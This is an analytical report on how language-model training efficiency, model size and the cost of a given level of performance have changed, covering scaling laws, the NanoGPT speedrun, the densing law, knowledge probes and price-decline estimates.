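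Sanderson and colleagues proposed in 2025 that some advances, including the transformer, depend on large amounts of compute, while others do not. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Sanderson's group estimated that switching to transformers improved training efficiency 20- to 50-fold at around 10¹⁹ operations, compared with about 1.7-fold for components such as rotary position encoding and layer normalization.

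### Balancing model size and data

The 2022 correction replaced the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, which favored larger models, with the 20-to-1 rule of Hoffmann and colleagues. It didn't change the network itself. Later researchers traced the earlier error to three causes: Kaplan's team had worked with small models, left out the parameters that represent the vocabulary, and used the same warm-up (an opening phase with smaller adjustments) for every run, however short.

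With 10²² operations, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 41 billion parameters and 40 billion training tokens. The 20-to-1 rule gives one with 9 billion parameters and about 180 billion tokens. Gundlach and colleagues used DeepMind's scaling law to derive a formula for the compute saved by switching rules. The saving is roughly 1.2-fold at 10²⁰ operations, 3.4-fold at 10²² and 18-fold at 10²⁴. The mistake therefore wasted little compute at the scale where Kaplan's team made it, but much more as models grew. The actual saving is less certain, because it is unclear how many developers had followed Kaplan's rule.

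### The total since 2012

By this accounting, a model trained with 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical amount for notable models in 2023, used its compute 3,360 times as efficiently as an LSTM would have. The table gives each change's share of the logarithm of that total gain.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Correction to size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
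| All scale-independent changes | 2.6-fold | 12% |

Most of the 2.6-fold gain comes from mixture-of-experts designs, which Gundlach and colleagues credit with a 2-fold gain based on earlier studies. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold estimate. Better data and tokenizers could explain some of the gap, but the researchers left them out because the published estimates were too uncertain.

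The 352-fold figure relies on a long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, assuming six operations per parameter per token, so the researchers extended their curves across a 65,000-fold increase in compute. The total gain would be 485-fold if the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller, and about 36,000-fold if it were 25 percent larger. The LSTMs may also have been at a disadvantage, since few researchers have worked out how best to scale them. The direction of the effect is better supported than its size. Droppo and Elibol also found in 2021 that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs at modelling speech.

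### If compute growth slows

Training compute for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year, and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with it. A study that tracks efficiency by date can record this as steady algorithmic progress, even in years when nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the problem with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers that use the same method but are each trained with more compute than the one before. Their efficiency rises 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

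If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much algorithmic progress would stop if compute stopped growing, although forecasters often treat it as independent of compute. Developers would also find it harder to discover the next big improvement, because a method that is far better at large scale may look no better than existing methods, or even worse, in a small-scale test.

This conclusion depends on future inventions resembling those made before 2023. The study does not cover reinforcement learning or newer ways of scaling mixture-of-experts models. A new method that helped equally at every scale would still bring gains without extra compute.

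### Better data, optimizers and attention

Estimates of the efficiency gain from better training data range from about 2-fold to 10-fold. Li and colleagues claimed a 10-fold gain in 2024 for a carefully filtered set of web pages, although most older web collections they tested were within 3-fold of one another. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) examines the researcher Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, using fewer than 30 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational value. The original was trained on roughly 100 billion tokens.

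Higher-quality text explains only part of that three- to fourfold saving. OpenAI had probably trained on the same text many times, which teaches a model less than new text does. Gundlach estimates that quality alone produced a two- to fourfold saving, but warns that FineWeb-Edu may simply resemble the HellaSwag questions.

The optimizer AdamW, which adapts the step size for each parameter, was 1.67 times as efficient as plain SGD in the ablations. The newer Muon optimizer adjusts each matrix of parameters as a whole so that a few directions do not dominate the update. A commenter on an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes estimated its efficiency gain at about 2-fold.

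Improvements to attention often save time or memory rather than operations. Byrnes (2026) writes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that FlashAttention, which computes attention while moving less data on the chip, made some training setups three times as fast. A commenter thought this factor applied only to the attention step. Other variants of attention reduce the memory a model needs for earlier tokens, which makes long texts practical, but Byrnes couldn't find a figure for how much they save in training.

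### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible to a loss of 3.28 on text from the FineWeb web collection. Contestants use eight Nvidia H100 chips and a model based on the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Every record comes with its code, so the records form an unusually complete history of small improvements.

The record training time fell from 45 minutes in May 2024 to 1.43 minutes by March 2026, according to METR's (2026) analysis of the first 77 records. Muon appeared in the third record. The twelfth achieved a 30 percent speedup by adopting FlexAttention, a new software tool for computing attention efficiently.

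Later gains were mostly small. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) lists about 75 steps in the history of the record since January 2025, most of which saved less than 3 percent. Upgrading to a newer version of the PyTorch software library saved 2.4 percent, and adding a table that gives the model extra information about each pair of neighbouring tokens saved 5.3 percent. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates for 16 changes, each of which saved between half a second and four seconds. Ten changes to the model or its training saved about 19 seconds in all, and six engineering changes saved about 9.

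The earlier steps on Brunborg's list cut the time from 214 seconds to 68, and the last two cut it to under 7. The first of those two combined several changes, including a much larger table of short token sequences and more low-precision arithmetic, and brought the time to 39.9 seconds. Brunborg then set a record of 6.7 seconds, published on 28 October 2026, by using the machine's idle CPUs. They process 37 billion tokens of text to build a table of which tokens tend to follow each short sequence. The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

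The hints shift part of the work from the network to a lookup table. On some passages that appear in the table's text, such as lines from *The Merchant of Venice*, the loss drops from 3.4–4.6 to below 0.2. Brunborg attributes most of the gain to common phrases and ordinary text rather than famous passages. Even so, two models with the same average loss may now have learned quite different things. A large model that already knows many of these phrases might also gain much less from the hints.

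Contestants achieved a 31-fold speedup by March 2026, or about 6.5-fold a year, but they started from an old design and spent much of the first year catching up with published research. METR attributes a 6.7-fold speedup to ideas taken directly from elsewhere, 3.0-fold to adapted ideas and only 1.6-fold to new inventions. Gundlach spreads the total gain over the seven years since GPT-2, which gives about 1.6-fold a year.

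Some of the improvements carry over to larger models. Chinese developers used Muon in Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, both very large models. When Gundlach compared speedrun methods at 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, the gains were similar, though slightly greater in the smaller model. However, DeepSeek-V4-Pro is about a thousand times the size of the larger model. Keller Jordan, who founded the contest, expects that some of the tricks will not scale. Prime Intellect, a company that has run AI agents on the speedrun, is not strongly convinced that such methods would be useful in real training.

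### How far the core learning algorithm has improved

Byrnes argues that few of the gains came from better learning algorithms. He estimates that changes to the core algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer and the 2022 correction, have improved training efficiency less than 10-fold, or about 30 percent a year. He attributes up to a 3-fold improvement to mixture-of-experts designs, less than 1.5-fold to several standard components, and, as a guess, 2-fold to newer ideas such as Muon.

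Byrnes checks his view against the cost of matching GPT-2. Karpathy beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests for about $73, compared with roughly $43,000 in 2019 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Many of the latest improvements to Karpathy's program came from the speedrun. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold fall could combine factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from software tuned to the hardware and 8 from better data. His view is therefore consistent with the total, but this split is weak evidence for it because only the hardware factor comes from a published trend.

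Gains from software tuning are also limited, because a chip cannot be busy more than 100 percent of the time. A commenter listed large training runs from 2019 to 2025 that used between 30 and 55 percent of their chips' peak speed, with no clear upward trend after 2022. Engineers work hard to stay at that level as they connect more chips.

Byrnes suspects that this effort explains part of a much higher estimate from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving about 4-fold a year, or 16,000-fold over seven years. Suppose a company buys more chips, its utilization falls from 60 to 40 percent, and its engineers bring it back to 60. Counting their work as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, on top of the full computing power of the new chips, counts the same improvement twice. Some commenters replied that Amodei was describing the current rate, which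 may be faster than in earlier years. Byrnes doubts that progress has sped up, since easy improvements should have been more plentiful in 2020.

He also attributes the 8-month halving time found by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues mostly to scale-dependent gains. A commenter objected that their regression should in principle be able to separate better methods from greater scale, because the data include models of many sizes from the same years, but conceded that the results are very noisy.

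Another objection is that Gundlach and colleagues tested only a few components, while recent models from DeepSeek and the Kimi series use dozens of others. Gundlach replied that these came after the period the paper covers. Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, raised his estimate from 3- to 5-fold up to 10-fold after such comments.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as an algorithm. Byrnes puts better data and reinforcement learning in separate categories, though he accepts that both matter. But a commenter pointed out that reinforcement learning lets a smaller model match a larger one, which is an efficiency gain by the usual definition. The commenter added that the practice problems it uses would be useless without the training method. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the move to reasoning models improved performance as much as a 10-fold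 increase in pretraining compute would, though those models cost more to run. Byrnes may well be right about the core algorithm, but so much of the recent progress has come after pretraining that his estimate is a poor guide to how much compute a given ability now takes.

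## Small models that match older large ones

Developers also need far fewer parameters than before to reach a given benchmark score. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2025* gives the best-known example. It found that in 2022, the smallest model to score above 60 percent on MMLU, the older and easier version of MMLU-Pro, was Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters. In 2024, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini exceeded 60 percent with 3.8 billion, a 142-fold reduction in about two years, or a halving every 3.4 months.

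Starting from PaLM makes the reduction look larger. Google trained PaLM on fewer than two tokens per parameter, so it was much larger than it needed to be. It also wasn't the smallest model to score above 60 percent that year. DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent with 70 billion parameters. The reduction from Chinchilla is 18-fold, or a halving about every 5.7 months. That is still fast, but two models are weak evidence of a trend.

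### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, looked for a trend in 29 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download). They define a model's capability density as

ρ = N̂/N

where N is the model's actual number of parameters and N̂ is its effective size, the number of parameters a reference model would need to get the same score. A model with a density of 2 performs as well as a reference model twice its size.

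To find a model's effective size, the researchers first trained six small reference models, with 5 million to 0.8 billion parameters, and fitted a scaling law to their loss on correct answers to benchmark questions. Models this small mostly guess on the benchmarks, so the researchers then used larger, well-trained models to fit an S-shaped curve that links loss to score. Finally, they used both formulas in reverse to convert the score of the model they were rating into a loss, and that loss into the size of a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens.

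On five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, the record density doubled about every 3.3 months. The first Llama models, from February 2023, had densities below 0.1, while Google's Gemma-2-9B and the Chinese model MiniCPM-3-4B reached about 3 in 2024. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a later version in November 2025. That version covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that pace, the model size needed for a given score falls almost 11-fold a year.

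One weakness of the measure is that the reference model always gets 1 trillion tokens, so a model trained on 15 trillion has a higher density even if its developer used no better methods. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in density largely to more and better training data. Part of the rise therefore comes from spending more on training.

The effective sizes are also extrapolated far beyond the reference models, the largest of which had only 0.8 billion parameters. As the loss approaches the lowest value that 1 trillion tokens allow, the effective size given by the formula approaches infinity, so a small difference in score between the best models can mean a huge difference in density. The researchers also acknowledge that some developers tune their models to popular benchmarks.

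The team also has a stake in the result. It develops the MiniCPM models, which are among the record holders, and it trained the reference models on MiniCPM-3's data.

Newer evidence suggests that the law cannot hold over long periods or for very small models. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) illustrates the law with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on MMLU. But a tenfold reduction in three years means that the size halved only every 11 months. Halving every 3.5 months, as the law predicts, would have cut the size about 1,250-fold, to 56 million parameters, and Li notes that even models with 135 and 270 million parameters score near chance on such tests. The early rate was probably so fast largely because the first open-weight models were poorly trained.

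The evidence that models of a given size are improving is much stronger than the evidence for how fast they are improving. Li compared 25 to 30 open-weight models on each test and found that scores at a fixed size rose by 0.6 percentage points a month on MMLU, 0.8 on MMLU-Pro and 2.0 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

### What fits on one graphics card

For users, the limit is often whether a model fits in their machine's memory. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models that fit on one gaming graphics card with the best models of any size. It estimated the memory needed as

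memory = parameters + cache + overhead

The cache holds intermediate results for the text the model has already processed. Epoch assumed about half a byte per parameter, a cache of 6.6 gibibytes for 8,000 tokens of text, and 2 gibibytes of overhead. Under these assumptions, Nvidia's RTX 4090 can hold a model with about 27 billion parameters, and its successor, the RTX 5090, can hold one with about 40 billion.

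Models within these limits trailed the frontier by an average of 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro and 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond. On LMArena, where users vote between two anonymous answers, the lag was 12.4 months. For example, the July 2025 version of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 53 on the index, one point above OpenAI's o1 from almost eight months earlier, but was still slightly behind o1 on LMArena.

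Better hardware accounts for some of this, since the RTX 5090 raised the size limit by more than 40 percent partway through the period. Willison (2024), in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, informally compares models run on the same laptop. In March 2023, the laptop could just about run a model of GPT-3's class. By the end of 2024, it ran several that Willison put in GPT-4's class, including Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, although they took up most of its 64 gigabytes of memory.

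The size limits are also too high for reasoning models, because an answer of 20,000 tokens needs a cache of about 15 gibibytes, which leaves room for only about 25 billion parameters on the RTX 5090. Epoch's data end in August 2025, so they don't show whether the lag stayed the same in 2026.

If small models keep matching older large ones, the trend matters for regulation. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) points out that any frontier capability would probably be available to everyone, without restrictions, in less than a year.

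### How developers shrink a model

Developers have several ways to make a model smaller or cheaper to run, and each saves something different.

| Method | What it reduces | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | parameters | more training compute |
| Distillation | parameters | training and running a larger model first |
| Pruning | parameters | retraining, and usually some ability |
| Quantization | memory per parameter | some accuracy, especially at very low precision |
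| Mixture of experts | operations per token | memory for all the parameters that are not in use |

#### Overtraining

Overtraining means training a model on more text than the 20 tokens per parameter that would make the best use of training compute. The constants that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Chinchilla Scaling*, their 2024 replication, show how much extra training this takes:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

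With Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters (N) and 1.4 trillion tokens (D), the size term is 0.081 and the data term is 0.075, for a loss of 1.974. Halving the number of parameters raises the size term to 0.104. To keep the same loss, the data term has to fall to 0.053, which takes 2.6 times as many tokens. With half the parameters and 2.6 times the tokens, training takes 1.3 times as much compute.

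| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1 |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 1.3 |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 1,680 | 5.2 |

Halving the size of the 70-billion-parameter model adds little training compute, but halving it again adds much more. The 35-billion-parameter model makes up for its extra training compute, relative to the 70-billion one, after processing about 2.5 trillion tokens in use, or 2.5 billion answers of 1,000 tokens. The 17.5-billion one has to process about 66 trillion tokens before it uses less total compute than the 35-billion one.

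By this formula, a third halving is impossible because a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could not reach Chinchilla's loss with any amount of text. Overtraining alone therefore can't explain how models of a few billion parameters match Chinchilla's benchmark scores. They also need better data, better designs or further training after pretraining.

The formula also roughly estimates how much overtraining raises capability density. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same predicted loss as a 23-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion. Its density would be 2.9 even without any improvement in method, which is close to the highest values that Xiao and colleagues found in 2024.

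#### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher" model. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) describes two versions. In the simpler one, the teacher writes training text for the student. The other requires access to the teacher's internals, such as the probability it assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities contain more information than the text because they show which other tokens would have fitted almost as well.

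DeepSeek took a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family and trained it on reasoning written by its own much larger R1 model. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek's version scored 62 percent on GPQA Diamond, compared with 47 percent for Alibaba's own chat version of the same size. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, the gain was only from 70 to 74 percent. DeepSeek's version writes out its reasoning before it answers, so each answer takes more computation even though the model is no larger.

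#### Pruning

Pruning removes the parts of a trained network that contribute least to its output. Developers usually train the remaining network further, often to imitate the original's outputs. Xiao and colleagues compared several pruned or distilled models with the larger models they came from. Only Gemma-2-9B, which Google distilled from a 27-billion-parameter model, had a higher density (the ratio of effective size to actual size) than its source. The others, including small Llama models derived from Llama 3.1 8B, had shrunk proportionally more in effective size than in actual size.

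The researchers suspect that developers had not trained the compressed models enough. If so, the result reflects common practice in 2024 more than a limit of the methods. A pruned model can also be useful at a lower density, because it may take much less work to make than a new model of the same size.

#### Quantization

Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits. A 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 38 gigabytes at about 4 bits, using Epoch's average of 0.54 bytes per parameter. The number of parameters and the number of operations per token stay the same, but the machine moves less data for each token, which usually makes the model faster.

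Storing a model's weights in fewer bits introduces rounding error. Epoch AI considers 4 bits common practice on consumer graphics cards, but warns that using fewer tends to reduce output quality noticeably.

#### Mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts model saves computation but not memory. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses only about 3 percent of its parameters for each token, but which ones it uses varies by token, so the machine has to keep them all available. At about half a byte each, its 1.6 trillion parameters would fill the memory of 27 RTX 5090 cards.

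According to Epoch AI, these models outperform ordinary models with the same number of active parameters but do worse than ordinary models with the same total. The design therefore suits a company with large servers better than someone with a single graphics card.

### What small models lose

Small models have caught up with older large ones mainly in reasoning, mathematics and coding, but they still know fewer facts.

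A general procedure, such as long division, takes up a fixed amount of space and works for any numbers. An isolated fact, such as the year a certain museum opened, can't be worked out from anything else, so the model has to store it. If the museum could have opened in any of 500 years, the answer contains about 9 bits of information.

Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found in experiments that language models store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, while Morris and colleagues put the capacity at about 3.6 bits, as Li reports. At these rates, storing the museum's opening year would take between 2.5 and 4.5 parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, Phi-3-mini could store just under 1 gigabyte of facts and PaLM 135 gigabytes. These capacities also limit quantization, because a parameter stored in 3 bits cannot hold 3.6 bits of knowledge.

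Li tested whether newer models store facts more efficiently. The test has 1,400 questions on topics ranging from famous facts to the founding years of little-known institutions and the research fields of obscure computer scientists. Across 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, size alone explained 91 percent of the variation in scores. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points. At that rate, a model 142 times smaller than another would score about 34 points lower.

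The release date made almost no difference. Among 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores at a fixed size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month (95 percent interval −0.04 to 0.33). If factual recall followed the densing law, they would have risen by 1.29 points a month. The central estimate means that the parameters needed for a given score on this test fell about 1.3-fold a year, or about 1.8-fold at the top of the interval. Progress may therefore be slow rather than zero, but it is far below the densing law's rate of 11-fold a year.

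Benjamin and Lawrence checked an earlier version of the work in *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. They found serious faults, including a scoring rule that contradicted the paper's description and 131 questions that were ambiguous or had wrong answers. (Li later removed 89 questions and changed the scoring.) The flat trend over time still held in every test they ran. They also point out that this trend doesn't refute the densing law in general, because Xiao and colleagues never meant the law to cover the recall of obscure facts.

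A mixture-of-experts model's total number of parameters predicts its score on Li's test much better than its number of active parameters does (R² of 0.67 against 0.41). Such a model can therefore store as many facts as its full size allows while doing only as much arithmetic as a much smaller one.

A small model can make up for some missing facts by searching documents or the web. Li cites work by Mallen and colleagues, who found that looking up facts works when a model fails to recall them. But searching takes time and adds text for the model to process.

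Small models may also be weaker outside the benchmarks that developers report. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than 6 to 12 months. The longer lag on LMArena is consistent with this, although users' votes also reflect style.

A small model's performance can vary widely between tests. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model from August 2025, was ten months behind the frontier on one benchmark and two years behind on another. In Epoch's data, it scores 61 percent on GPQA Diamond, slightly above Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. On MMLU-Pro it scores 52 percent, far below Sonnet's 77 percent and close to the 49 percent of Claude 2, from July 2023.

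Erdil also expects small models to fall behind larger ones on long tasks. A smaller model may lose track of a long text or miss complicated patterns, so extra reasoning helps it less than it would help a larger one. This is only a prediction, but it suggests that short tests may make small models look better than they are.

### Whether small models need large ones to teach them

If small models improve mainly by copying large ones, they can't replace the large ones, and a small model's cost includes the cost of training its larger teacher model. Many strong small models do have a larger teacher, including DeepSeek's distilled models and Gemma-2-9B. Erdil thinks OpenAI and Anthropic probably distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models too, though neither company has confirmed it.

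Shared mistakes provide some indirect evidence that models are trained on text from other models. Li looked at obscure questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often they gave the same wrong answer. The median was zero for models from different companies, while versions of the same model typically matched 30 to 55 percent of the time. Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 matched GPT-4o, Llama 3 70B and models from Mistral and Alibaba 36 to 50 percent of the time, which Li takes as a sign that Baidu trained it heavily on text from several other models. But the comparisons often rest on a few dozen questions or fewer, and two models can learn the same error from the same web page.

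Other improvements don't need a teacher model. Overtraining only takes more text and compute, and reinforcement learning only needs a way to check answers. Alibaba used reinforcement learning to train QwQ-32B, which is the same size as DeepSeek's distilled model and scored about the same (59 percent on GPQA Diamond and 76 percent on MMLU-Pro). But large models often help indirectly. To build FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational web pages used in the GPT-2 reproduction, Hugging Face had Llama 3 70B grade a sample of pages and then trained a small classifier on the grades.

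Small models would probably keep improving for a while if nobody trained a larger one, because developers could still use existing large models to train them further. But they would probably improve more slowly, and a small model can't learn more facts than its own parameters can hold.

### How frontier models grew, shrank and grew again

The largest models did not grow steadily either. OpenAI's first GPT model had 117 million parameters in 2018, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020, about 1,500 times as many. GPT-4, released in March 2023, probably had about 1.8 trillion, although OpenAI has never confirmed a figure. At the time, many people expected OpenAI to train a much larger successor within a couple of years, according to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*.

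Frontier models shrank. Erdil estimated in December 2024, based on speed and price, that GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 400 billion. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second, compared with at most 55 for GPT-4 Turbo, and charged a third as much per token. Erdil compared these figures with the estimated cost of running GPT-4 on Nvidia's H200 chips and put GPT-4o at about an eighth of GPT-4's size, but warned that the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

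A major reason was demand after ChatGPT's release, when companies were spending so much on inference that overtraining and distilling smaller models saved money. The 2022 correction to the balance of model size and training data also favoured smaller models. So did reasoning models, which write many tokens for each answer and so benefit more from being fast and cheap to run. Meta increased the training data from 2 trillion tokens for Llama 2 70B to 15 trillion for Llama 3 70B and kept the size the same. Developers also began to promote families of small models. *Smaller Is Beautiful* lists Microsoft's Phi-3, with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters, and Hugging Face's SmolLM, with as few as 135 million.

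Erdil did not expect the shrinkage to last, since the correction could happen only once and demand was unlikely to jump so suddenly again. He estimated an 80 percent chance that most of the next generation would be larger than GPT-4, and a 60 percent chance that frontier models would then grow less than tenfold over three years.

The sizes of open-weight models have risen since then.

| Model | Year | Total parameters | Basis |
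|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | disclosed |
| PaLM | 2022 | 540 billion | disclosed |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 1.8 trillion | estimate |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 200 billion | estimate |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | disclosed |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | 1 trillion | disclosed |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2026 | 1.6 trillion | disclosed |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | 1.5 to 4.7 trillion | disputed estimates |

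The sizes of closed models are much less certain. Li estimates them from how many facts the models can recall, and puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 3.5 trillion. The 90 percent interval for GPT-5.5 runs from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. An earlier version of Li's paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion, and Benjamin and Lawrence got about 1.5 trillion after correcting the faults they found. They regard the spread as evidence against the method's estimates for closed models, including their own.

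Refusals also distort the results. Li's estimate for Claude Opus falls from 892 billion parameters for version 4.5 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li attributes the drop to more frequent refusals by the later models, not a smaller size.

Li's test casts some doubt on Erdil's estimate of how much frontier models shrank in 2024. GPT-4 scored 68.6 percent and GPT-4o 65.4 percent. On Li's scale, these scores imply a 1.6-fold difference in size, while Erdil inferred a roughly eightfold difference from speed and price. The error margins are wide enough for Erdil to be right, and GPT-4o may have run faster partly because it used fewer of its parameters for each token.

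The leading open-weight models again have nearly as many total parameters as GPT-4 is estimated to have. They use only a small share of those parameters for each token, so they still need less arithmetic per token than GPT-3 did, at least for short texts.

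## The falling price of a given level of performance

The price of using AI at a fixed level of performance has also fallen quickly, but estimates of the rate range from less than 2-fold to 900-fold a year. Much of the variation arises because researchers measure the price of different things (a token, a test or a correct answer), and because some track only the cheapest models while others track all models on the market.

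### From tokens to correct answers

Reasoning models can make an answer more expensive even when each token is cheaper. If an older model costs $10 per million tokens and writes 500 tokens to answer a question, the answer costs half a cent. With a newer model that costs $2 per million tokens but writes 10,000 tokens, the answer costs 2 cents.

Researchers can avoid this problem by counting the tokens each model uses on a benchmark and multiplying by the price. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, go a step further and calculate the expected cost of a correct answer:

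cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt / probability that the attempt is correct

A model that costs 1 cent per attempt and succeeds one time in ten has a cost-of-pass of 10 cents. A model that costs 5 cents per attempt and almost always succeeds is cheaper by this measure. If a model can never solve a problem, its cost-of-pass is infinite, so the researchers also consider the cost of hiring a human expert and use whichever option is cheaper.

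The best model depends on the task. Adding two-digit numbers costs about 400 times as much with OpenAI's o1 as with the small Llama 3.1 8B, because o1 generates long reasoning for sums that the small model can do without it. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the average cost, including paying an expert when the model fails, is $14.01 with GPT-4o and $2.85 with o1, even though o1 costs more per token.

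Erol and colleagues found that the lowest available cost of solving hard mathematics problems halved every few months between May 2024 and February 2025. They also tested two common ways of raising accuracy, taking the majority answer from several attempts and asking the model to revise its work, but the gains rarely justified the extra cost.

### Three estimates of the fall

Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI published an influential early estimate of how fast these prices fall in March 2025. They took the score of an older model, such as GPT-4's 33 percent on GPQA Diamond, and fitted a line to the per-token prices of the cheapest models that later matched it. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku matched its score a year later for 50 cents, and Microsoft's Phi-4 did so in December 2024 for 12 cents. By the fitted line, the price of matching GPT-4's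 score fell by a factor of 40 a year. Across six benchmarks and a range of scores, prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year.

The highest rates come from very short periods. For GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, the fitted trend is a price drop of about 870-fold a year, but it is based on only four models released within seven months. The actual price fell 62-fold in that time, from $7.50 to 12 cents. One of the slowest series, for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on MMLU, covers 19 months, in which the price fell from $2.00 to 7 cents. Epoch AI warned that the fastest drops were recent and might not persist. Using prices per token probably distorted these comparisons little, since the models were ordinary chat models, but it would be misleading for the reasoning models that followed.

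Gundlach and colleagues, in *The Price of Progress*, priced whole benchmark runs instead. They recovered old price lists from the Internet Archive, took the cheapest seller of each model, and multiplied its prices by the number of tokens the model had used. They then fitted

ln(price) = constant + β₁·ln(odds of a correct answer) + β₂·time

where β₂ gives the change in price at a constant score. For models on the cost-performance frontier, the price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (90 percent interval, 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold on AIME (5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the estimate was 4.7-fold, but with only 13 data points the interval also allows for rising prices.

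Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why these rates are lower than most of Epoch AI's. They counted the extra tokens that reasoning models use, their data begin in April 2024 and so miss the first rapid price cuts, and they had almost ten times as many models per benchmark. They agreed that prices fall faster at higher scores. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

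Epoch AI returned to the question in September 2026 with *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), which tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. The cost fell by 47 percent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year, faster than for any earlier technology in the comparison. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year in mathematics and 7- to 10-fold in games.

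The decline is faster than average at first, then steadily slows. The cost of a given score falls 75-fold a year when a model first reaches it, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, suggest that the first company to reach a level can charge a premium until competitors catch up. The first model to reach a score is also often a large, expensive one built for the highest possible performance, which leaves a lot of room for savings.

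### An example that outruns the average

Roodman and Bye illustrate the trend with the price of scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond. An OpenAI reasoning model released on January 31, 2025 reached that score at 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched it at 0.04 cents, a 725-fold drop. Roodman and Bye call the earlier model o3, but the release date they give is that of the smaller o3-mini.

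The cost in the example fell at least 80-fold a year. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, it would have fallen about 47-fold in 18 months, to 0.6 cents. Even if the initial rate of 75-fold a year had lasted all 18 months, the cost would have fallen slightly less than it did.

A price cut may explain part of the difference. Luna cost $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens at its launch in early July 2026, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). OpenAI lowered the price by 80 percent on July 30 (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026). Ignoring the cost of input, 0.04 cents buys at most 67 output tokens at the original price and up to 333 at the lower price, which is a more plausible length for an answer to a hard science question. If the example uses the lower price, the drop at Luna's launch was only 145-fold, or somewhat over 30-fold a year.

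OpenAI attributed the cut to more efficient operation. But the same model's price fell by 80% within a month, which shows how much a measured rate of decline can depend on one company's pricing decision.

### Prices across the whole market

All three studies follow the cheapest models that reach a score. Economists who measure inflation need a broader figure, because most buyers do not switch to the cheapest suitable model the day it appears. Two studies from late 2026 provide one by estimating, in simplified form,

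ln(price per token) = constant + β·capability + month

The month term shows how the price of constant capability changes across all the models on sale.

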